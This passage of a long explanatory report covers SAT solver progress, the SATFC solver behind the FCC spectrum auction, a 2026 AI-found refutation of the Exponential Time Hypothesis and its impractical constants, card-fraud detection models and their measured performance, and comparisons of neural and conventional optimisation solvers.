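New solvers on the old machine did slightly better individually than old solvers on the new one. As groups they tied, with 124 formulas each solved by at least one solver. Better software or better hardware alone therefore added 37 formulas to the original 87, while both together added 111. The combined gain may exceed the sum of the separate gains partly because developers tune their programs for current machines. MapleSat, which won the 2019 competition, was the best solver on the 2019 server but the worst of the new ones on the old PC. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* cites the experiment as evidence that algorithmic progress dominates, but a tie doesn't support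 that conclusion.

The experiment leaves out two things that would favour software. All three old solvers already learned clauses, so the test misses the largest improvement. Fichte and colleagues separately ran teaching programs that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style without hardware tricks. On the 2019 server, his backtracking program solved four formulas and his CDCL program solved 98. Simplifying the formulas with a preprocessor raised the backtracking program's total to 45, so learning was not the only thing that mattered. The experiment also excludes recent competition formulas, many of which are too large to run on a 1999 machine.

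### The television auction

In 2016 and 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, bought television stations' licences and sold the frequencies to wireless companies. The sale raised $19.8 billion, of which $10.05 billion went to 175 broadcasters. Stations that stayed on the air had to fit into fewer channels without interfering with their neighbours. Assigning the channels is the map-colouring problem, with stations as countries and channels as colours, and it is NP-complete.

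The auction depended on solving this problem tens of thousands of times. The FCC offered each station a price to give up its licence and lowered the price in steps. Before each cut, software had to check that if the station refused, it could still get a channel along with every station that had already refused. If it could not, the price froze. If the software ran out of time, the auction assumed the station could not get a channel, which was safe but meant paying the station more than necessary.

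A team led by Kevin Leyton-Brown at the University of British Columbia built the solver, SATFC. The FCC allowed it a minute per problem. Its SAT formula has a variable for each pairing of station and channel, which is true if the station gets that channel. A full national problem has about 73,000 variables and 2.9 million clauses. In *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (2017), Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown tested SATFC on 10,000 problems from 20 simulated auctions, leaving out the easy ones in which the new station fits without moving any other.

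| Method | Solved within one minute |
|---|---|
| General integer-programming solvers (CPLEX and Gurobi) | under half |
| Best of 20 SAT solvers, standard settings | 79.96% |
| All 20 SAT solvers in parallel | 81.58% |
| SATFC, tuned for the auction | 96.03% |

The tuning was largely automatic. The team listed every design choice it thought might help, 191 settings in all, including which solver to run and how to simplify the formula. A program then tried combinations on problems from the FCC's simulations and used the results to predict which to try next. Once it had a good solver, it searched for another that did well where the first one failed, and continued until it had eight to run in parallel.

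Several of the choices exploited features of the auction. Each problem adds one station to a set that already has a working assignment, so the solver can start from that assignment. If a set of stations fits, so does every smaller set within it, so one stored answer settles many later problems. *Solving the Station Repacking Problem* (Fréchette, Newman and Leyton-Brown, 2016) measured these effects on a different set of problems, of which the best standard solver solved under three quarters. Starting that solver from the previous assignment raised its share to 85.4%, and the store of old answers alone solved 98.2%. The complete program solved 99.6%.

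The 2017 figure of 96.03% is probably the better guide to how well SATFC solves new problems, because the team tested it that year on simulations they had written separately. In the 2016 test, the practice and test problems could come from the same simulated auction, which favours stored answers, although SATFC still solved 98% without them.

In simulated national auctions, solving the last few per cent of problems saved a lot of money. SATFC solved 99.902% of all problems, including the easy ones, and the off-the-shelf solver picoSAT solved 99.765%, a difference of about one problem in 730. The auctions with picoSAT cost $987 million more on average, a rise of about half. SATFC's developers ran these simulations, using station values from a model. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) argues that without the best techniques for NP-complete problems the FCC would have needed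 another kind of auction.

The auction's design also avoided the harder problem of choosing which stations to buy out so as to lose the least value. Newman and colleagues could not solve this optimisation problem for the whole country even with several days of computing, but they could solve it for 218 stations around New York. There, the auction with SATFC lost only 4.8% more value than the best possible choice, although it only required answering a series of yes-or-no questions.

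### Why industrial formulas are easy, and which are not

The usual explanation is that formulas from industry have a hidden structure, which solvers exploit without explicitly detecting it. Researchers have tried to identify this structure.

One proposal is that such formulas have small backdoors, which are sets of variables that, once set, leave a formula that a fast method can solve. If a formula with 10,000 variables has a backdoor of 20, then trying all 2²⁰ settings of those 20, about a million, solves it. This would explain how a large formula can be easy. But a solver does not know which variables form the backdoor, and finding them is itself a hard problem, so a small backdoor doesn't guarantee that CDCL will solve the formula quickly.

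Another proposal is that the variables form communities, groups whose members share many clauses with one another and few with outsiders. Suppose a formula has 100 variables, and ten of them are the only links between two groups of 45. For each of the 2¹⁰ settings of the links, a solver can deal with each group separately, so it needs about 2⁵⁶ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Measures of community structure correlate with how fast solvers run. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* points out that this gives no guarantee for any particular formula. One of the communities could itself be a hard formula.

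Some algorithms look for a particular structure and are guaranteed to run quickly if it is there. But CDCL is a different algorithm, so these guarantees do not explain why it works. In 2014 Vardi again pointed out that theory could not explain the success of SAT solvers. Understanding has since improved, but the 2023 paper *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* still lists the reasons for that success among the field's open questions.

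Why solvers fail on some formulas is better understood. When a CDCL solver reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, its learned clauses form a proof that uses a single rule, resolution, which derives "Y or Z" from "X or Y" and "not X or Z". Logicians have found families of formulas whose shortest resolution proofs are exponentially long, so a plain CDCL solver must take exponential time on them, however well it guesses. This holds even if P = NP, because the limit applies only to this method.

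One example is formulas with parity rules, which require an odd or an even number of certain variables to be true. A system of such rules is easy to solve with school algebra but awkward to express as clauses. In 2020 Fichte and colleagues found that the modern solver Glucose solved almost all the formulas from a 1992–93 challenge in less than a second each, but could not solve five parity formulas from that set in 15 minutes. Some solvers now include Gaussian elimination to handle parity rules.

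Random formulas are hard too, especially 3-SAT formulas with about 4.26 clauses per variable, the ratio at which they switch from nearly always satisfiable to nearly always unsatisfiable. Random formulas have no communities for a solver to exploit. Formulas that encode breaking a cipher are also hard.

### The conjecture that fell

Theorists believed that 3-SAT is not in P and, more precisely, that solving it takes exponential time. Exhaustive search over n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. John D. Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) describes an algorithm from 1985 that takes about 1.618ⁿ, which at n = 100 is about 2⁶⁹ instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Later algorithms lowered the base further. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that the base cannot be lowered all the way to 1, because there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn)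 steps. This is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under a stronger version, SETH, the lowest possible base approaches 2 as clauses get longer.

Two AI systems refuted both versions in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens (pieces of text) with no human input. OpenAI's paper, also produced by an internal model, is dated 17 October. Both companies released machine-checked proofs in the proof language Lean. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but that bound is still enough to refute ETH. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali published simplified proofs within days, and *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites an elementary proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass from November.

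Apart from a factor that grows only polynomially, OpenAI's algorithm takes

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, where the O stands for a constant multiple that does not depend on n. It also counts the satisfying settings, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there is one.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one version of the method with a formula that has three variables and the clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃". Each clause scores 1 if it is true and 0 if not. Multiplying the two scores for each of the eight settings and adding up the products gives the number of satisfying settings, which is 5. Because both clauses contain x₂, the total can't be found by counting the two halves separately and multiplying.

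Now let the second clause read a blend, (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃, in place of x₂. If x₃ is true, the second clause is true whatever T is, and the first has three satisfying settings. If x₃ is false, the second clause scores (1 − T)x₂, so each of the two settings with x₂ true adds 1 − T. The total is

3 + 2(1 − T) = 5 − 2T

At T = 0 this is the original count. At T = 1 the second clause no longer mentions x₂, and the formula splits into two independent parts with 3 and 1 satisfying settings, giving 3 × 1 = 3. The algorithm can compute the line's value and slope at T = 1, where the formula splits, and follow the line back to T = 0 to get 5.

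For a large formula, the line becomes a high-degree curve, and the algorithm needs many points and rates of change to determine it. A hard formula also never splits into independent groups of variables. At the chosen values of T, each group still affects the others through a few summaries, such as how many of its variables are true, and the algorithm must go through every combination of summary values. Larger groups need fewer summaries but take longer to count. The proof balances these two effects so that each group becomes a smaller fraction of the formula as n grows.

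The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. Anthropic's algorithm works differently, but it shows why. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes it as a recursion on a network, in which each extra level squares the number of nodes and divides the exponent by about √2. Halving the exponent therefore takes two levels, which raises the original number of nodes to the fourth power.

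### Fast only at impossible sizes

The formula for OpenAI's running time shows how little it saves. Ignoring the hidden constant, the exponent is n multiplied by log₂log₂n / √log₂n:

| Variables (n) | log₂log₂n / √log₂n |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.05 |
| 1 million | 0.97 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 0.66 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.32 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.13 |

At a million variables, the algorithm would take 2^970,000 steps instead of the 2^1,000,000 needed for exhaustive search. If the hidden constant were 2 instead of 1, the algorithm would not beat exhaustive search until n reached 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, which is within a factor of roughly a thousand of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

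The real constants are much worse. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked through the paper's own parameter choices and found that the algorithm with the best bound is exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The version that splits the formula with a variable T is exhaustive search below about 2^(10¹⁰) variables. Dias and Lima found that, for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the proven running time drops below 2ⁿ only once the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

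Majdoddin compared Anthropic's algorithm with the best existing ones rather than with exhaustive search. For counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, the break-even size was 2^33858 clauses. Within days of the paper's release, working with Claude models, he reduced it to about 2^420, which is still far beyond any possible computer. For 3-SAT in general, it remains around 2^(8.6 billion) variables. He also proved that no algorithm built on the same grid design can beat the best existing ones at that task below about 2^6000 variables, however well its developers tune it. Both companies' papers state that their algorithms are not for practical use.

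Fortnow went further in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicting that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL. He gave no argument there, and Majdoddin's limit covers only one family of designs. But any rival would have to be faster than CDCL on industrial formulas that CDCL already solves in seconds, where improving the worst case does not help. If a successor proved useful, it would more likely do so first on random formulas.

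Algorithms with equally small savings disproved two other conjectures in the same month. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and theorists had believed that this needs about n² steps. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reports that Anthropic found an algorithm that takes n^1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves under 2% of the steps, and it would save no time if each step were even slightly slower. The other algorithm finds the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network in n^2.9995 steps instead of n³.

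Progress in solving SAT has therefore been largely independent of progress in understanding how hard it is. ETH stood from 1999 to 2026, while CDCL solvers went from novelties to everyday engineering tools. Anyone who read the conjecture in 1999 as a forecast about chip checking would have been badly wrong, even though nothing that happened in chip checking contradicted it. It would also be a mistake to read the 2026 refutation as a sign that chip checking will get faster.

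### What the refutation changed

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that researchers had published hundreds, perhaps thousands, of lower bounds that assume ETH. One example is the claim that finding k mutual friends among n people takes roughly n^k steps in the worst case, so no method is much faster than trying every group. Such claims may still be true, but their existing proofs no longer establish them.

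The refutation gives new algorithms for some problems but not others. Vertex cover, the friendship-covering problem, translates into SAT without adding many variables, so it now has an algorithm with a slowly shrinking exponent too. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains why this does not obviously work for problems whose solution must be connected. The natural translation for n points needs about n log n variables. At n = 2¹⁰⁰, that is 100 times as many variables, and the exponent is about 65n, compared with n for trying every subset of the points. For the same reason, the refutation gave nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, as Fortnow noted on the Computational Complexity blog.

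Brunner and colleagues propose rebuilding most of the lost results on an older, weaker conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. They show that this conjecture is equivalent to ruling out any 3-SAT algorithm that takes 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for some fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are much slower than that. At n = 2¹⁰⁰, an algorithm with ε = 0.1 would divide the exponent by 1,024, while OpenAI's formula, with a constant of 1, divides it by 1.5.

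Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-blogger, suggests similar replacements for all three fallen conjectures, such as a limit of n^1.5 for 3SUM, and jokes that they will last until AI finds an algorithm slightly faster than the new limit. As with ETH, the evidence for the replacements is mostly that many people have looked for a faster algorithm and nobody has found one.

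## Card-fraud detection

Card-fraud detection means estimating the chance that a criminal is behind each payment. Unlike crew scheduling, delivery routing and SAT, it has no NP-hardness result, but it is hard for other reasons. Fraud is rare, and banks often learn which payments were fraudulent only weeks later. Each decision must be made within a fraction of a second, and criminals change their methods when a detector stops them. Computers now score billions of card payments, but official figures suggest the problem is only partly solved, because much of the fraud has moved to places where scoring helps less.

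### Why most alarms are false

About one in 1,000 online payments is fraudulent, according to Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account of the payment company's fraud detector, Radar. A detector that never raised an alarm would therefore be right 99.9% of the time, so accuracy is a useless measure here.

If a detector catches 90% of fraud, the share of its alarms that are correct depends mostly on how often it wrongly flags a good payment.

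| | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Good payments flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| All payments flagged | 10,890 | 1,899 |
| Share of flagged payments that are fraud | 8% | 47% |

At the 1% rate, even a detector that caught every fraud would raise the share only to 9%.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on what each mistake costs. The average loss from online card fraud in Britain was £132 in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banking trade body. Suppose that wrongly stopping a customer costs £10 in lost trade and phone calls. The detector with 1% false alarms then prevents £118,800 of fraud and costs £99,900 in wrongly stopped payments, a net gain of £18,900. With 0.1% false alarms, the net gain is £108,810, nearly six times as much. If wrongly stopping a customer cost £12, the detector with 1% false alarms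 would lose money.

Stripe reports that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. This figure means little without the share of fraud caught, since any detector can reduce its false alarms by flagging fewer payments. A fairer test is to block a fixed share of payments, say the riskiest 0.5%, and measure how much of the fraud they contain. Blocking 0.5% of payments at random would catch 0.5% of the fraud on average.

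### Late answers and short deadlines

*Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes the practical constraints. A system typically has 20 to 1,000 milliseconds to decide, and if it takes too long the payment generally goes through. Much of the evidence comes from chargebacks, in which a cardholder disputes a payment and the bank reclaims the money from the merchant. These can take weeks or months to arrive. Human reviewers answer within minutes or hours, but they can check only some payments. Rejected payments are weak evidence, because a blocked payment never produces a chargeback and the firm discovers that it blocked a legitimate one only if the customer complains.

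A detector can therefore learn from many old transactions with settled outcomes or from the few recent ones that investigators have checked. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that trains a classifier on each group and takes a weighted average of the two scores. The delay in learning outcomes also hides new kinds of fraud. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) explains that until the outcomes arrive, a firm can notice a change in fraud only if the payments themselves start to look different.

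Fraudsters can adapt within minutes. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one attack on the payment platform of Ant International, the researchers' employer. When the first payment was refused, the fraudster tried another card on the same device and internet address. When that was also refused, the fraudster changed both the card and the device but kept the address. The third attempt succeeded, two minutes after the first.

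### From written rules to boosted trees

Early systems used hand-written rules, such as a limit on the size of a payment or a list of blocked addresses. According to Stripe's *AI for fraud detection*, these worked until criminals figured them out. For example, someone who discovers that a bank checks payments above £500 can keep each payment below that amount.

In the early 1990s the American company HNC Software began selling Falcon, which scored card payments with a neural network, a program that adjusts its own internal numbers to fit examples. The network could find patterns in past fraud, so banks no longer had to write down every one. *Minimizing the Societal Cost of Credit Card Fraud* (2019) counts CARDWATCH, another early neural-network system, as a cornerstone of the field. It also names late labels, meaning delays in learning which payments were fraudulent, as a major drawback of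 the approach, especially for networks that are slow to train.

Boosted decision trees later became the usual method. The model starts with the same low score for every payment. One small tree might raise the score if the card has made more than five payments in the past hour. Developers fit the next tree to the errors that remain. That tree might lower the score for small payments on buses, since commuters often make many of them. The final score is the sum of many such adjustments, which a computer can calculate very quickly. *FraudTransformer* (2025) describes boosted trees as strong baselines with little delay, and *Multi-Stream Temporal Fusion for Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) still calls them the industry standard.

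Fraud models that rely on summaries engineers choose in advance can miss patterns in the order of payments. Five payments that climb from £1 to £400 have the same count and total as the same five in reverse order, but the first sequence looks more like a thief testing a card. Neural networks can take the sequence itself as input.

Stripe combined boosted trees with a neural network until mid-2022. Removing the trees without replacing them would have cut the share of fraud caught by 1.5%, so its engineers built a larger network with parallel branches to take their place. Training time fell by more than 85%, to under two hours, which let the engineers test several ideas in a day. Training on ten times as much data still improved the network significantly.

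### Graphs and payment foundation models

A fraudster who keeps switching cards defeats a model that looks at each card alone. Graph methods link accounts, cards, devices and merchants, so a new card can look suspicious because of the device it is used on. The benefit varies a lot between datasets. Han and colleagues added graph information to a model and tested it on four public datasets using PR-AUC, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are genuine as the detector flags more cases, starting with the most suspicious. PR-AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.85 on a set of financial transactions but barely changed on a set of Bitcoin transactions, going from 0.658 to 0.660.

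Several companies announced payment foundation models in 2025 and 2026. These models address the shortage of fraud examples. A developer first trains a large network on ordinary payments, without fraud labels, and then adapts it to fraud detection and other tasks. Visa's model, described in *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025), learns to predict a card's next payment, including its amount and merchant, and whether the payment network will approve the current one. *CADENCE* (2026) reports training on six billion card transactions. Revolut, a financial technology company, trained its model by hiding parts of customers' records and making the model fill them in. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) reports using 24 billion events from 26 million users.

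Most published gains are the companies' own figures, and they are hard to interpret. Visa reports a 111% improvement over its production systems in detecting abnormal behaviour. Revolut publishes only relative improvements because it considers the absolute numbers commercially sensitive. A relative gain doesn't show how much fraud remains, since doubling the share caught could mean going from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%.

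In 2025 Stripe announced that its foundation model had raised detection of card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64% "practically overnight". In these attacks, criminals try stolen cards to find which ones still work. The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model* gives the rise as 59% to 97%, which is a relative increase of 64%. If those figures are right, the share of attacks missed fell suddenly from 41% to 3%. But card testing tends to produce many similar attempts, so it is probably easier to spot than a single purchase with a stolen card.

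Han and colleagues provide better evidence, although they too work for the company whose model they tested. From June to October 2026, Ant International randomly assigned payments to one of three models. During the first eight weeks the models only scored payments, and the researchers later checked how much of the fraud was in the 0.5% of payments each model had rated riskiest. For about the next ten weeks, the company stopped the 0.5% that each model rated riskiest.

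| Model | Share of fraud in the riskiest 0.5% | Chargeback rate when in use, compared with boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, refitted periodically | 7.4% | — |
| Earlier neural network | 16.5% | 12% lower |
| Foundation model | 29.8% | 26% lower |

The columns are consistent. If the foundation model stops 29.8% of fraud, it misses 70.2%, which is 24% less than the 92.6% the trees miss. It therefore finds four times as much fraud but cuts losses by only about a quarter, because both models miss most fraud at this budget.

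The headline result is larger, a 37.9% reduction in the loss rate over the whole trial. This is puzzling because the models stopped nothing in the first stage, which should have made the overall reduction smaller. The 26% figure is safer, but it is based on losses recorded by 25 October, eleven days after the trial ended, when many chargebacks would not yet have arrived.

Fraud models can score much better on public data than on live payments. On a synthetic dataset from IBM, Ant's model placed 83% of the fraud among the 0.5% of transactions it rated riskiest, nearly three times the share it placed there on live payments.

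The researchers also removed parts of the model and tested it on a sample of past payments. The full model found 10.1% of the fraud within the budget. Without the graph it found 5.5%, and without payment histories only 1.8%. These numbers are noisy (the full model's result varied by about three percentage points between runs), but the histories clearly matter most. Training on unlabelled payments helped most where fraud examples were scarcest. On one Hong Kong dataset, which had only 732 fraud examples for training, the pretrained model found 27.8% of the fraud using a tenth of the labels, while the same network without pretraining found 10.4% using all of them.

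The fraud check has to finish between a customer's click and the confirmation, and Ant allows 250 milliseconds for it. Fetching the payment histories takes 50 to 60 milliseconds, and running the model takes 47 on average. Ant runs the graph calculations in advance.

### How detectors decay

A fraud detector can get worse without anyone changing it, whereas a crew-scheduling method that works this year will work on similar timetables next year. Mao and colleagues showed that a fixed model did worse on later payments than on payments from the period it had learned from. They addressed this by giving the model recent fraud rates as inputs, over both a short and a long window. For example, the model might learn that products with a recent fraud rate above 5% are risky. When criminals switch to a different product, its fraud rate rises and the model treats it as risky without retraining. The rates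 lag behind actual fraud, though, because chargebacks on the newest payments are still to come.

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) measured how fraud detectors decay on IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of 590,540 online payments with a fraud rate of 3.5%. Ozechi trained the detectors on the earliest 60% of the payments and tested them on four later periods. One was an isolation forest, which looks for unusual payments and uses no fraud labels. Its PR-AUC fell by 46% between the first test period and the last. Versions retrained on newer data did up to 9% better but also declined. A lower fraud rate reduces PR-AUC by itself, but the rate fell only from 4.3% to 3.8%, too little to explain the drop.

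A random forest, which learns from labelled fraud, showed no significant decline over the same periods, even though more than half of the input features had shifted each time. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) reports a similar contrast on the same data. It measures performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen good payment. Over time, AUC fell by 0.0017 for boosted trees and by 0.0626 for a neural network that reads sequences. Decay therefore depends heavily on the method, and boosted trees, the older method, held up better in this comparison.

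Both tests probably understate the problem. The criminals in a stored dataset were reacting to the detector running at the time, and they can't react to the one under test. Ant's live trial avoids this, but ten weeks of stopping payments is too short to show how well its model will work after criminals have had a year to study it.

Decay also limits how much a company can gain by adding years of older data. Ostroukhov and colleagues trained on a 25-month window because older events may reflect products and behaviour that no longer exist and can make predictions worse.

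### What happened to fraud

Britain has the clearest long-running data on card fraud. UK Finance, whose members include the banks, reports both the losses and the fraud that the industry stopped.

| UK-issued cards | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | £618 million | £595 million |
| Losses per £100 spent | 8.4p | 5.7p |
| Cases | 1.8 million | 3.8 million |
| Share of attempted fraud stopped, by value | 61% | 69% |
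| Losses from counterfeit cards | £37 million | £5 million |
| Losses from online, phone and mail-order purchases | £432 million | £424 million |

The share of attempted fraud that was prevented, calculated here from the report's totals, stayed between 61% and 65% until 2023 and then rose by about two points a year. If better models contributed, they did so gradually. UK Finance attributes the fall in counterfeiting mainly to chips in cards, and credits one-time passcodes and other customer checks with cutting the average loss per case. Online purchases now account for 71% of card-fraud losses and 85% of cases.

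In the United States, by contrast, losses on debit and prepaid cards from large issuers rose from 7.8 cents per $100 in 2011 to 17.6 cents in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*. Over a similar period, payments made without the physical card grew from 9.6% of all debit payments to 34.4%, but this explains only part of the rise. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed found that on networks such as Visa's and Mastercard's, fraud with the card present still cost 14.2 cents per $100 in 2023, eight years after the country moved to chip cards. The comparable rate in Europe was 0.7 cents. Card-issuing banks' share of debit fraud losses fell from 60% in 2011 to 28% in 2023 as merchants and cardholders bore more, which may have weakened the banks' incentive to invest in detection.

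EBA (2025), the European Banking Authority's announcement of its joint report with the European Central Bank, puts fraud across all kinds of payment at about 0.002% of the value of transactions. That share was stable, but the total rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. The announcement reports a 29% rise in card fraud, but a summary of the report by the law firm A&O Shearman gives 4%.

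Criminals have increasingly turned to deceiving the customer. In Britain, losses from scams in which victims approve the payment themselves rose from £421 million in 2020 to £576 million in 2025, nearly as much as the losses from all card fraud. The average scam of this kind cost about £2,300, compared with £158 for a card fraud. In the European figures, customers bore about 85% of the losses on bank transfers, mainly because of such scams. Criminals also persuade people to reveal one-time passcodes, then use them to approve purchases or add the card to a digital wallet.

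A detector that looks for signs of an impostor finds few when the real customer uses their usual phone to send money to a new payee. Fake investment schemes often start with small payments that don't look unusual. Now that banks have tightened checks on transfers, some scammers ask victims to approve card payments instead, according to Which?'s *Watch out for the 'hybrid' payment scam that banks refuse to refund*. Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, which sells fraud-detection software, compares fraud to a balloon that expands elsewhere when squeezed.

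### How far fraud detection is solved

Fraud detection is routine in the sense that software decides on a payment in well under a second, and card losses in Britain stay below 6p per £100, which banks and merchants can treat as a cost of doing business. Unauthorised card fraud in Britain is close to a solved problem, if solved means handling the instances people need, to the quality they need, in the time they have. Scams in which the victim approves the payment are not close to solved by that standard, and neither is fraud on American debit cards.

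No bound shows how close a card-fraud detector comes to the best possible, so the problem isn't solved in the way that Air France's crew scheduling is. Some fraudulent payments may look exactly like genuine ones, and nobody knows how many. Ant's best model misses 70% of fraud at its budget, and the researchers can't tell how much of that a better detector could have caught.

The largest differences in fraud rates seem to come from changing how people pay. European law requires strong customer authentication, such as a passcode in addition to the card details, for many payments. The European report found card fraud 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require these checks. The fraud rate for American cards used in person is 20 times Europe's. Cross-border purchases and American shopping habits differ in other ways too, so neither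 comparison isolates the effect of authentication. But both gaps are far larger than the 26% reduction in chargebacks from Ant's best model.

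## Learned and AI-written optimisation methods

Unlike fraud, an optimisation problem has an exact definition, and people have spent decades writing methods for it, so a learned method faces strong competition. Training a neural network to replace the solver and produce the answer itself has mostly failed to beat good conventional baselines. Keeping the solver and letting a model make some of its choices has given useful speed-ups on families of similar instances. Code written by language models has improved some of the best existing solvers, though usually by small amounts.

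### Networks that build routes

Many neural routing methods build a tour one stop at a time, like the nearest-neighbour heuristic. Nearest neighbour picks the closest unvisited stop, while the neural method picks the unvisited stop with the best score, which a network calculates from the map and the route so far. Other designs score every link at once, or start from a complete tour and repeatedly rebuild parts of it. Developers can train the network to copy a conventional solver's tours, though it is then unlikely to beat that solver, or let it try many tours and reward it for short ones.

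Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*, count 344 such methods. Developers usually train and test them on cities placed uniformly at random. Ba and colleagues repeated that test, then ran the methods on 228 travelling salesman instances from public libraries, including real towns and chip layouts. The table shows how much longer the tours were, on average, than the best known ones.

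| Method | 100 random cities | Library, under 1,000 cities | Library, 10,000 cities or more | Library instances finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 24.7% | 25.3% | 25.0% | 228 |
| Random insertion (simple heuristic) | 9.7% | 10.6% | 16.4% | 228 |
| BQ (neural, builds a tour) | 0.35% | 5.0% | 52.0% | 164 |
| DRHG (neural, improves a tour) | 0.0003% | 0.10% | 4.5% | 228 |
| LKH-3 (conventional) | 0% | 0.00% | 0.08% | 228 |

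BQ looks excellent on random cities, but on the largest library instances it did worse than nearest neighbour and finished only four of the 50. DRHG was the best neural method overall, but on instances with fewer than 1,000 cities it took an average of 770 seconds on a graphics processor. LKH-3, a version of Helsgaun's program, found better tours in about eight seconds.

Ba and colleagues switched off extra search steps that developers often add, which makes some neural methods look worse than they are in use. But those steps can account for much of a method's performance. On the smaller library instances, a method called GFACS came within 0.7% of the best known tour when its last round included local search, which is hand-written, and was 32% away without it.

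Neural networks also lag behind column generation on small vehicle routing problems. In *Beyond Decoupled Decisions*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested three published neural solvers on instances with 6 to 18 customers and time windows, after further training on similar instances. The best solver's solutions were 8% above the lower bound on average, while column generation's whole-number solutions were 0.56% above it.

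Speed is the usual argument for accepting worse routes, since a trained network answers quickly. Afifi (2026), in *An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers*, measured whether the energy saved per answer repays the energy spent on training. The task was vehicle routing with 50 customers, and both methods had to stay within 5% of the best known cost. Training one network took 4.62 million joules, about 1.3 kilowatt-hours. It then used 6.6 joules per instance, against 40.7 for hybrid genetic search running for ten seconds:

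instances needed to break even = 4,620,000 / 34.09 ≈ 135,500

A delivery company could reach that number. But hybrid genetic search still got within 5% when it was stopped after ten rounds instead of running for ten seconds, and it used 0.18 joules. Compared with this shorter run, the network never saves energy overall.

### The dispute over independent sets

An independent set is a group of people in a network with no friendships among them, and finding the largest one is NP-hard. (Everyone outside it forms a smallest vertex cover.) In *Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks* (2021), researchers at Amazon proposed training a small network afresh on each instance. The network gives each person a number between 0 and 1, and training lowers this total:

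total = P × (sum, over all friendships, of the two friends' numbers multiplied together) − (sum of everyone's numbers)

Suppose A and B are friends, and so are B and C. Putting A and C in the group (a 1 each) and leaving B out (a 0) gives a total of −2. Putting all three in gives 2P − 3, which is 1 at the researchers' setting of P = 2, so training moves away from that answer. The program then reads off who is in the group and, if any two of them are friends, removes one.

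The researchers concluded that their method matched or beat existing solvers and could handle millions of variables. For independent sets, though, they compared it with only one existing solver, whose running time grows roughly as n^2.9, on networks of at most a few hundred people. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, tested a much simpler greedy method. It repeatedly picks the person with the fewest remaining friends for the group, then deletes that person and those friends from the network. On random networks where everyone has five friends, the greedy method's groups were 6% larger than the neural network's. With a million people, it was more than 10,000 times faster, running on a laptop.

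*Reply to* (Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber, 2023) defended the method, explaining that the original basic neural network was a demonstration. A different type of neural network with P = 10 matched the greedy method when everyone has three friends, though a small gap remained at five. With a simplified final check for clashes, the method's running time grew as n^0.8, compared with n^1.15 for the greedy method. The paper also argued that the comparison was unrepresentative because greedy methods do well when friendship networks are sparse.

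The first point isn't enough to support the original claim, because the greedy algorithm was only the minimum standard. With three friends each, the improved network reached 94.7% of the theoretical upper limit, while simulated annealing, a standard random search, reaches 98.4%. The network's running time grows more slowly with problem size, but that matters only if the network isn't much slower to begin with. If it were still 100 times slower at a million people, it would catch up only at about 500 billion.

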